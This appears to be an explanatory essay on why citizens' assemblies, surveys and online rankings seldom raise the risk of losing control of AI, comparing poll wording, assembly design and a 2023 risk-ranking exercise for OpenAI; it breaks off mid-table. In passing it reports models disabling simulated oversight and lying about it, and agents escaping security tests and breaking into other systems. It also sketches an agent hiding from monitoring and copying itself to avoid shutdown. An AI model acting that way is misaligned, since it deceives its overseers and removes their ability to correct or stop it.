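# Why public deliberations on AI rarely raise the risk of losing control of it

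## What loss of control means and how the public is consulted on AI

Governments, universities, companies and campaign groups use various methods to find out what ordinary people want done about artificial intelligence (AI). Some run opinion surveys. Others invite written comments, set up websites where people rank one another's statements, or convene citizens' assemblies, in which residents picked by lot spend several days learning about a subject and then write proposals. The results often differ, and they differ sharply on the risk that AI systems could escape human control.

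Large majorities say they worry about losing control of AI when pollsters ask about it. But when a few dozen people from the same population meet to write proposals on AI, systems that nobody can switch off hardly feature in their final list. They ask instead for retraining for workers, AI lessons in schools, protection of personal data, labels on deepfakes, and someone to be held responsible when software gets a decision wrong.

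### Three senses of control

Loss of control here means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines it slightly more strictly, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, an AI agent with access to cloud servers might pursue a goal its developers never intended, hide its activity from their monitoring software, and copy itself to other machines when they try to shut it down.

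According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require an AI system to have capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. Researchers have seen some of this behavior in the laboratory, where models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

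They do not agree on the term either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from legislation, policy reports and research. The definitions differ on how capable a system must be, whether people lose "control" or "oversight", and whether they could ever get it back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including losses that people could reverse. Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale, in which "deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent catastrophe such as extinction. Deviation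 does not meet the definition used here, because people can still put things right. Bounded loss of control does, so a citizen can raise loss of control without mentioning extinction.

Human oversight is a person's power to check, change or overrule a particular decision made with AI. A caseworker who can reject a program's advice to stop a family's benefits has this power. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people in charge to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. If a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Loss of control is the case in which the stop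 button that Article 14 relies on doesn't work.

In its everyday sense, control means control over one's own life, without machines or companies taking over one's choices, work or thinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this separately from loss of control, under human autonomy. In one study it cites, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the chatbot suggested. In another, clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after they began working with AI support. The people in these studies had come to rely on systems that worked more or less as their makers intended, and none of them faced a system that resisted correction.

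*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that loss of control can be separated from worries about dependence on AI. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It objects that most writing on the subject asks whether people can constrain AI, while people care about whether they can still get the things they want, such as a reliable supply of food. On this view, AI far below superintelligence could make humans lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly agrees. It recognises "passive" loss of control, in which society relies on AI so heavily that human control erodes, although its chapter on loss of control deals with the "active" kind. If Chin and colleagues are right, a citizens' panel that worries about dependence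 on AI is already discussing loss of control, and the subject comes up in public deliberations more often than it seems to.

There is some truth in this, but merging the senses would hide what needs explaining, which is why public deliberations rarely raise the risk of losing control of AI. A measure that keeps clinicians in practice does nothing about a system that evades shutdown, and a right to have an official review an automated decision does little. So for each consultation, we need to ask which of the three senses participants raised. Their wording alone may not show this, because "humans must stay in control" could express any of them. We also need to look at what participants wanted done.

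### Surveys, open calls and online rankings

In a survey, pollsters ask individuals a fixed list of questions, usually with a set of possible answers. The answers represent the population statistically if the pollsters draw a random sample. The OECD's guide for public authorities, *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*, points out that surveys open to anybody are not representative in this way. Because pollsters choose the questions, they can ask everyone about loss of control, but then the worry comes from the questionnaire. A concern is prompted if people endorse it when somebody names it to them, and unprompted if they name it themselves. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe ordinary polling as collecting instinctive opinions on constrained options. Respondents answer on the spot, without having to justify their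 views or hear other people's.

In an open call for comments, a government publishes a document or some questions and anyone may reply in writing, but in practice few do. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 510 submissions to a call on AI in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Individuals sent about three quarters of the American comments but only 36% of those that Australia published, and in Colombia academics sent more than half. None of the three governments advertised its call widely. According to the OECD guide, comment periods favour established organisations, which have the time and staff to prepare a submission, and open calls in general attract a disproportionate number of older, male, well-educated and affluent people.

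The government also picks the subject. The American call concerned AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) developers release openly, and the Colombian one concerned a roadmap for ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. A citizen worried about loss of control could have written in about it, though under a heading meant for another subject.

Online ranking platforms let participants supply some of the statements. Organisers post a prompt, participants respond with their views, and the software shows these to other participants, who vote on them. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) calls such tools collective response systems and dates the first ones (All Our Ideas, Polis and Remesh) to the early 2010s.

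On Polis, participants see one statement at a time and vote on it. The votes are recorded in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. The software uses this table to identify people who tend to vote alike, and it can pick out statements that are popular among people who otherwise have little in common. The convener, the person or body that sets up the consultation, keeps a good deal of power throughout. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, lists what the convener controls: the introduction to the topic, the seed statements (those available at the start), the order in which statements appear, the moderation of new statements and, perhaps most important, who hears about the conversation.

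All Our Ideas shows two statements side by side, and the participant picks one or declines to decide. *Wiki surveys* (2012) describes how the New York City Mayor's Office used it from October 2010 to gather ideas for the city's sustainability plan. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses, roughly 22 each, and submitted 464 new ideas. The organisers had to approve each new idea before others could vote on it.

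These methods affect what the results mean. Pairwise choices yield a relative ranking, so a risk can finish near the bottom because people fear other things more, even if nearly all of them fear it. A search for common ground has a different bias, because it leaves out worries that half the participants hold strongly and the other half reject.

### Inside a mini-public

A mini-public is a small group of residents, usually chosen by lot, that learns about an issue, discusses it and reports its views. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' panels and deliberative polls are all mini-publics, though *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) notes that the names suggest different sizes, lengths and kinds of question. Assemblies and panels end with recommendations, while a deliberative poll ends by repeating the survey that participants took at the start.

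Before any resident is involved, a commissioner, normally a public authority, decides to hold the assembly, pays for it and sets its question. *Before the Assembly*, a practical guide from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, recommends that the commissioner appoint a separate operator to run the assembly and an oversight group to guard its independence. It also warns that the framing of the issue influences every other part of the design. Framing means how organisers present a subject, and so what participants take to be open for discussion. In the Council of Europe's nine-step scheme, the organisers define the question, team, budget and governance before recruiting members at step five.

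The operator recruits participants by sortition. It sends 2,000 to 30,000 invitations to randomly chosen people, then draws from those who volunteer a group that matches the population in age, gender, place of residence and a marker of social position such as education. Local assemblies often have 25 to 40 members and national ones 100 or more. Only about 8 to 13% of those invited typically accept, according to Revel and Pénigaud, so the group may differ from the population in traits the operator doesn't balance for, such as interest in politics.

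In the learning phase, members read an information kit, which DemocracyNext suggests should be 50 to 200 pages long, and question speakers invited by the organisers, known as resource persons. The project team, made up of people from the commissioner and the operator, appoints a content group of experts and stakeholders, which writes the kit and draws up the list of speakers. Members should be able to ask for more speakers if they notice a gap, but gaps are hard to notice for people who are new to a subject.

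Discussion then moves to small groups, where trained facilitators try to make sure that everybody speaks. Members generate ideas, weigh them and draft recommendations over several rounds. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* suggests showing the drafts to the commissioner and to interested organisations, who may comment on their clarity, but members decide the final wording. Members then vote on each recommendation separately, and it needs 75 to 80% support to enter the report. In an assembly of 60 with a threshold of 75%, 16 members can block a proposal that the other 44 support. Members present the report to the commissioner, who decides what to do with it.

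Research cited in *From Clicks to Consensus* found that elites cannot easily manipulate mini-publics through framing. Revel and Pénigaud, however, call dependence on sponsors and organising committees the major weakness of citizens' assemblies, which have so far struggled to redefine the issues they are given. These claims can both be true, because a group may see through a slanted argument about the question it was given and still never ask whether it was the right question.

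### What a published report can show

The final report of a public deliberation records only the ideas that survived to the end. DemocracyNext advises organisers to keep small-group discussions private, so outsiders seldom know what people said in them. If loss of control is missing from the recommendations, perhaps nobody mentioned it, but it is equally possible that someone raised it on the first morning and let it go, that a drafting group folded it into a line about "safe and trustworthy AI", or that two thirds of participants backed it but that was too few for it to pass. Agendas, briefing material and recordings of speakers are more helpful, where organisers publish them, because they at least show what information participants were given.

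Governments, universities, companies or campaign groups convened most of these exercises, although organisers and commentators sometimes call them "grassroots". Cost alone makes an outside convener likely. DemocracyNext gives a range from 47,500 US dollars for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a large national one in France. The residents' views may be entirely their own, but someone else created the occasion for expressing them and usually chose the topic.

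### Candidate explanations

Several explanations could account for the near-absence of loss of control from citizens' proposals, and more than one may hold at once.

1. The question: commissioners ask about something nearer to hand, such as AI at work or in public services, and participants answer what they were asked.
2. The speakers: resource persons rarely talk about loss of control, and participants build on what they hear.
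3. The organisers: the groups that run consultations and the groups that warn of catastrophic risk occupy different places in the movement ecology (the organisations active on an issue, their strategies and funders, and how they relate to one another), and they seldom work together.
4. The form of the output: a report has to consist of recommendations that a commissioner can carry out and a large majority can accept, and loss of control does not readily yield any.
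5. The credibility of the risk: participants know of it but find it too remote or too speculative to spend their few days on.
6. The surveys: people endorse the worry when a questionnaire names it, but do not hold it firmly enough to bring it up themselves.

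## What opinion surveys find with and without prompting

The share of people who say they worry about losing control of AI depends heavily on how a pollster asks. In American surveys from 2026, the figures range from almost three quarters who fear for human survival to 6% who count AI among their top political issues, and a person can have that fear without ranking AI as a top issue. This matters when comparing surveys with citizens' assemblies, because most survey questions ask people whether they share a particular worry, whereas assembly members have to come up with ideas and then choose between them.

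### When the pollster names the risk

One of the highest figures comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), which asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

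"Could potentially" makes it easy to agree, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly say yes. In March 2026 YouGov, another polling company, used a stronger verb and asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. Only 41% were very or somewhat concerned, although "a technology" covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. The two polls were six months apart, so the wording can't account for the whole 32-point gap, but it probably explains a good part of it.

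The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

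People who favor "human control" of AI can mean human oversight rather than preventing a loss of control. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person. Most respondents (81%) preferred a combination of AI and a human, while 14% preferred a human alone and 3% AI alone. Someone who wants a radiologist to check the scan might well tell AP-NORC that human control is very important and mean only that kind of oversight.

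Europeans answer prompted questions similarly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) put concern about loss-of-control scenarios at around 60% across various polls. These include a June 2025 survey by one of their organisations, the Seismic Foundation, of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland.

At least in the United States, general attitudes toward AI do not depend much on how the question is worded. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. But people can dislike AI for reasons other than the risk of losing control of it.

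### When people have to choose

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. The 73% therefore includes people who expect AI to threaten human survival because somebody uses it as a weapon. That AI might obey its user perfectly, so the 73% doesn't measure fear of losing control of AI.

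AI ranks even lower when respondents choose from a longer list. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens which threats were "most likely to cause human extinction" and let them select up to three. Of these respondents, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% a meteor or asteroid, and 16% robots or artificial intelligence. The share choosing AI was 21% among people under 30 and 11% among those over 65.

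An earlier YouGov poll asked people how concerned they were about each of nine threats separately. AI came fifth there as well, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%). When people could choose only "up to three" threats, the nuclear figure was about a sixth lower than in the separate ratings, while the AI figure fell by more than half. The comparison is rough because the polls are from different years and use different lists, but it is consistent with many people ranking AI fourth or fifth among their fears and few ranking it first.

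Ranking AI against ordinary political issues has a stronger effect. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Although 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and listed AI.

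A question about top issues measures what people want from politics now, and a person can leave a danger off that list and still take it seriously. A voter may expect extinction to be two hundred years away, doubt that any politician could prevent it, or be more concerned about paying rent.

Australians gave a milder version of the same answer in January 2026, when 2,010 adults rated how important ten issues were to them personally for Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026). AI came eighth, with 68% calling it very or moderately important, compared with 87% for digital privacy, 83% for the future of employment and 80% for misinformation. AI plays a part in all three, so people may be counting their worries about AI under other issues, as Trippenbach and colleagues think. In the five countries Seismic surveyed, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment,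 yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

The biggest survey specifically about AI fears comes from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude. YouGov ran the poll online in November and December 2025, and Anthropic published results in June 2026. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* gives the sample as 51,993 people aged 16 and over. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64% overall, and cognitive dependency came second, at 56%. Cognitive dependency means that people stop thinking for themselves, so it is a fear about control over one's own life. Losing control of AI was not among the top two fears.

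The research firm Public First got a different result when it polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job displacement and misuse. The one-third figure is hard to reconcile with Jain's 6%. The time horizon may explain some of the difference, because people thinking five years ahead have less reason to list current prices. It also matters that Jain's respondents could name only two issues. Even so, the Public First results make it difficult to maintain that concern about loss of control disappears whenever people have to set priorities.

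### In people's own words

Of all survey questions, open ones are most like the first morning of an assembly, before anyone has drafted anything. Few pollsters ask them, because someone then has to read and categorize thousands of answers.

The Australian pollster Roy Morgan collected such answers in October 2025. Some were about losing critical thinking, learning and creativity. Nineteen percent of respondents described AI as unreliable, typically as confident but wrong, and 18% mentioned the electricity and water data centres use and the waste they produce. These worries come from using AI at work, seeing children use it, or reading about a nearby data centre.

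YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open conversations with Americans. The most common topic, raised by 63%, was how AI can help with everyday activities. YouGov sums up the interviews as a demand for AI that "helps without taking over". Here "taking over" probably refers to people losing control over their own lives rather than to a machine rebellion, because YouGov pairs the phrase with wishes for AI to stay optional, transparent and accountable to the public.

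The same ambiguity affects the worldwide figures that Wanyoike (2026), in *What worries people about AI*, takes from a digital trends report. Unreliability is the top concern at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and "autonomy and agency" at 21.9%; cognitive atrophy is at 16.3%. Wanyoike connects "autonomy and agency" to a loss of human control, but the category could equally include people who feel that an app makes too many of their choices.

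Public First is again the exception. Many of its respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Some may have meant something as mild as what YouGov's respondents said, but the scenarios are more specific than a general mood. Their answers are the best evidence that a fair number of people raise something like loss of control in their own words.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, is probably more typical. His main concern was that self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate would take jobs, including his own. He may also fear for human survival, as most Americans say they do, but a reporter who asks only for someone's main concern won't learn about their other fears.

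### Why the formats disagree

A survey respondent can say they are very concerned about privacy, jobs, pandemics and AI in turn, without being asked which should get funding. Some people also agree with almost anything an interviewer says, which slightly raises every measure of concern.

When people rank their worries about AI, or choose between two at a time as on All Our Ideas, the score for loss of control depends on which other worries the pollsters included.

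When a question is open-ended, people mention what comes to mind quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has caught a chatbot making up a reference can easily recall an example of unreliability, but almost nobody has encountered an AI system that refused to shut down. Ignorance of AI explains less than it used to, since only 3% of the 5,119 Americans whom Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in February had heard nothing at all about it.

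Suppose that 100 people rate three worries from 0 to 10, and that a pollster counts anyone who gives a 6 or more as worried. They fall into four groups:

| Group | People | Job loss | Privacy | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 28 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| D | 20 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Groups A, B and C all rate loss of control at 7 or higher, so 80% of people say they are worried about it when a poll names it. If the pollster asks for people's two biggest worries, only groups B and C include it, and the figure falls to 30%. Only the two people in group C rank it first, so it is the top worry for 2%. All three figures are correct for the same people at the same time.

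An assembly generates ideas in a format like the open question and votes on them in a format like the prompted one, so a proposal that would pass may never reach a vote. Suppose an assembly of 40 is drawn at random from a large population with the same proportions of A, B, C and D, and each member proposes a recommendation on their biggest worry. The chance that nobody proposes one on loss of control is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. If somebody did propose one and everyone worried about loss of control voted for it, it would get about 80% of the vote, enough for the 75% threshold that DemocracyNext suggests.

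Minority worries have a better chance in real assemblies than in this example, since members make more than one suggestion and influence each other. Their chances can also be worse, because people who worry about something may not support a particular measure against it. But the example shows that the outcome may change if just one speaker or one line in the information kit names the risk, as the pollster does.

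### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Organisers might have a good reason to leave out loss of control. Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that the warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. If that were true, spending an hour on loss of control might make a panel less alert to other harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with plans registered in advance and a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its potential benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how concerned the groups were about the different kinds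 of risk.

The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The distraction argument therefore failed in the form these experiments could test. The same order of concern appears when surveys ask people to rank their worries.

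The experiments measured concern, and a person can become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about another. An assembly, however, has limited hours and can make only a limited number of recommendations. A session on loss of control could leave members as worried about discrimination as before and still use the time they would have spent discussing it. The results make it hard to defend leaving out loss of control on the grounds that raising it would reduce concern about other harms, but they don't settle how much time it deserves.

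### From survey answers to political action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about something other than extinction from AI. They take that risk seriously and want the public to press governments for stronger rules.

A survey of 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey used maximum difference scaling, in which each respondent saw four random messages at a time and picked the best and the worst. Each respondent did this 15 times, so each message appeared roughly 3,500 times.

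Jobs came first among the six themes, and the theme of children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it came fourth.

The ranking is solid enough, but three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about a subject. One badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. A better message about existential risk might have scored higher too. Trippenbach and colleagues say that they tested few of the vast range of possible messages.

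This ranking is weaker evidence about political action. Respondents only compared messages and did not sign or write anything. Such a comparison ranks one message last even if all of them would have worked. Existential risk could come last and still move a tenth of the population, which would be an enormous movement. The paper's focus groups are stronger evidence against the inference. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue and often considered retraining their own responsibility. The winning theme may therefore be one that people find compelling but take no political action on.

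Google searches provide some evidence from people's behaviour. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several years of prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This supports the paper's main point, but searching is a very small political act, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search data are volatile and predict sustained mobilisation poorly.

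To explain the result, they argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms for AI specifically. The first also fits their data badly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death, yet they outperformed the messages about existential risk. The third fits better, because people have seen pictures of Hiroshima and can imagine a bomb. It would also explain why assembly members who talk about AI from their own experience end up discussing schools and workplaces.

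Trippenbach and colleagues do not think this is disastrous for controlling catastrophic risk. They argue that the remedies for a chatbot that harms children (testing before release, independent audits, liability, and protection for whistleblowers) would also give governments some control over more dangerous systems. On this view, a citizens' panel could help prevent loss of control without mentioning it. The argument has some force for audits and testing, provided that rule-makers design them with dangerous systems in mind. An audit of how a chatbot talks to teenagers does not test whether an agent can copy itself to another server. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that campaigns on everyday harms might lead only to age limits.

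### Before and after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped security tests and broken into other organisations' systems. If people overlook loss of control because they have never seen an example, more of them should have thought of it after these incidents.

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare, and most of the available pairs of polls concern AI in general. The cleanest comparison comes from Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 44% expected more harm in April 2025 and 55% in March 2026. In September 2026, after the incidents, the figure was 53%. Opinion worsened a good deal, but it did so before the summer.

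The figures on the pace of AI are consistent with this. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. The Pew and AP-NORC figures are not directly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and almost none of AP-NORC's were. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75%, which makes the apparent change from February to September a decline. The differences between pollsters are probably larger than any change in opinion over the summer.

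Fear of extinction may have followed a different pattern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Many other events in those three years could have contributed to the rise, and a general reaction to the summer's incidents should have shown up among conservatives too. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, shows a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. By then the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had rejected one, so partisanship is as plausible a cause as the incidents.

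Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July, mostly before the incidents became known. Repeating the same questions could provide a better test by showing what changed. Even a clear rise in fear of losing control might not bring the subject into citizens' proposals, however, because other worries are growing too. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. To move up in a ranking of concerns, fear of losing control would have to grow faster than fear of job loss.

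## The Collective Intelligence Project's risk ranking for OpenAI (2023)

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise in which people could add their own worries about AI, whereas most surveys let them rank only those a pollster has listed. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, visited a page on All Our Ideas. It showed them the start of a sentence, "When it comes to making AI safe for the public", followed by "I want to make sure…". They chose between pairs of possible endings and could write new ones. OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant discussing the results with some participants and responding to the report.

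The organiser is an American non-profit founded by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, who had previously worked on AI at DeepMind and Microsoft. Their exercise dates from an early stage of the technology. They thought every user should know, among other things, that a chatbot cannot remember what somebody told it the day before, which is no longer true of many chatbots. Participants were judging programs that answered questions, and few people had then used an AI agent that acts on its own.

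### A question that OpenAI could act on

Internally, the organisers asked which risks of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) the American public wanted to measure and mitigate, and how. They wanted answers that researchers could turn into evaluations, tests of what a model does or how it affects its users.

Siddarth explained the choice in OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a conversation recorded that July. The organisers had also considered asking about training data, human feedback and terms of service. They chose evaluations because people need to know what a model can do before they can decide much else about it. Evaluations also don't require consensus, since a company can test for both manipulation and bias without anyone deciding which is worse. Lama Ahmad, who worked on the project at OpenAI, at first doubted that this was the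 right question to ask the public, but came to like it because AI companies could act on the answers.

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but people might also want a say in whether a company should build such a model at all. This question didn't cover that. It did allow for concerns about loss of control, because the organisers suggested addressing worries about advanced AI with evaluations of "power-seeking, misaligned, agentic, or existentially risky behavior".

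### Ninety-two statements to start with

The organisers wrote 92 seed statements so that the first visitors to the website would have something to vote on. They first listed possible concerns under three headings: the nature of the harm, the people affected, and how the harm would be measured and reduced. They then put each concern into plain words, for example "The language model does not pretend to be human". Participants added 44 statements that passed moderation, for a total of 136.

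Seed statements may also help participants understand the task and keep to it. For the organisation's next project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on them on Polis, then trained a model for Anthropic on the results. In pilots without seed statements, participants were often confused and made proposals outside the project's scope.

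Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that their seeds made a material difference, because only 21 of the 275 statements in their final pool (8%) were seeds. That argument doesn't work for the OpenAI exercise, where seeds made up 68% of the final pool. If the software had drawn pairs at random from that pool, about nine in ten would have included at least one seed. The share would have been even higher in the first days, before participants had added many statements.

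### How a pairwise score works

Each vote gives one statement a win and the other a loss. The organisers say their "priority score" is based on the ratio of wins to losses. The published scores run from 20 to 67, which is consistent with each score being the percentage of votes that the statement won. If so, a statement that wins as often as it loses scores 50.

Suppose a quarter of voters fear losing control of AI more than anything else and choose a statement about it whatever the alternative. The other three quarters are not very interested and choose it in one contest out of three. In 400 contests, the statement wins all 100 votes from the first group and 100 of the 300 votes from the second. It therefore has 200 wins and 200 losses, a score of 50.

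A statement that companies should be honest about what their products can do might be nobody's first choice, but if everyone mildly prefers it to most of the alternatives and chooses it in three contests out of five, it scores 60. That puts it well ahead of the statement that terrifies a quarter of the population, which scores 50. A third statement, which leaves everyone so indifferent that they choose at random, also scores 50. A reader would need the individual votes to tell these last two apart.

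A statement's score also depends on which other statements are in the pool. Suppose a statement about loss of control wins 60% of its contests against statements about other risks but only 30% against statements about rules and supervision. It scores 50 if a third of its opponents are about rules and supervision, and 57 if only a tenth are. Whoever writes most of the statements therefore affects the scores of all of them, even if none of the statements they write are slanted.

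Scores based on agreement can be harder on a minority. Huang and colleagues divided their participants into two groups, each made up of people who tended to vote alike, and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They did this to stop a majority from imposing rules on everybody else, which is sensible for a chatbot that everybody will use. Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. A statement supported by 95% of one group and half of the other would score 0.475 and be excluded, as would one supported by three quarters of each group, which would score 0.56.

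OpenAI also funded *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), which asked an international group what the priorities for governing AI should be. Half of the participants worked in or around AI, and the organisers advertised partly through the newsletter of Effective Altruism London, part of a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risk from AI. Yet none of the nine clusters of ideas in the results is about loss of control. Before mapping the clusters, however, Devine and colleagues removed statements that had too few votes or on which fewer than 75% of voters gave the same answer, which cut the number of statements from 389 to 250. Any statements about loss of control that divided participants would therefore have been removed.

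### What the moderators removed

The organisers of the OpenAI exercise set their moderation rules in advance. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, offensive or irrelevant, and those they "could not action on". Their example of the last kind was "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

There is a reasonable case for this rule, since the exercise was meant to tell researchers what to test, and no test follows from the view that AI shouldn't exist. But whether a statement can be acted on depends on its audience. A company that sells AI is unlikely to stop because of an online poll, but a parliament can ban or pause a technology, and the organisers addressed some of their recommendations to governments. In the later project with Anthropic, moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because of a technical limit, as the model had no means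 of reporting anything. Giving up AI is technically easy, and the obstacle is that the audience doesn't want to do it.

The person who objected to dabbling may have been thinking of jobs or religion rather than loss of control. But a halt is one of the more obvious requests from someone who thinks nobody will be able to stop these systems later, and the rule excluded it from the vote.

It also makes one of the main findings lopsided. The organisers concluded that people "categorically reject" a Wild West approach to AI, partly because the lowest score, 20, went to a proposal to scrap regulations and "let it run wild". Moderators had left that proposal in, so participants could vote on having no rules but not on having no AI.

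The closest surviving statement was that AI models are dangerous and should be regulated "like nuclear weapons". It scored 35, the third-lowest result, so a call for a ban might well have scored badly too. But this is weak evidence, because the statement fits the opening of the sentence badly and makes two claims at once. Someone who wants strict rules may still dislike the comparison to nuclear weapons, and a simple call for "sufficient regulations" scored 66.

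### Where loss of control finished

That statement ranked second. The top statement, which scored 67, was that people should fully understand what the models are and how they work, and that over-reliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". The statements ranked third to fifth were that there should be controls against hate speech, violence and false information (64), that AI should help people and not hurt them (64), and that nobody should use it for subversive purposes (63).

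The organisers then sorted all the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. The category counts add up to 166, but there were only 136 statements, so some evidently counted in more than one category.

| Rank | Category | Statements | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Managing risk |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Managing risk |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | Managing risk |
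| 4 | Misuse | 19 | A risk |
| 5 | Performance and truthfulness | 12 | A risk |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | A risk |
| 7 | Ecosystem (the AI industry) | 6 | A risk |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 14 | A risk |
| 9 | Social and economic | 21 | A risk |
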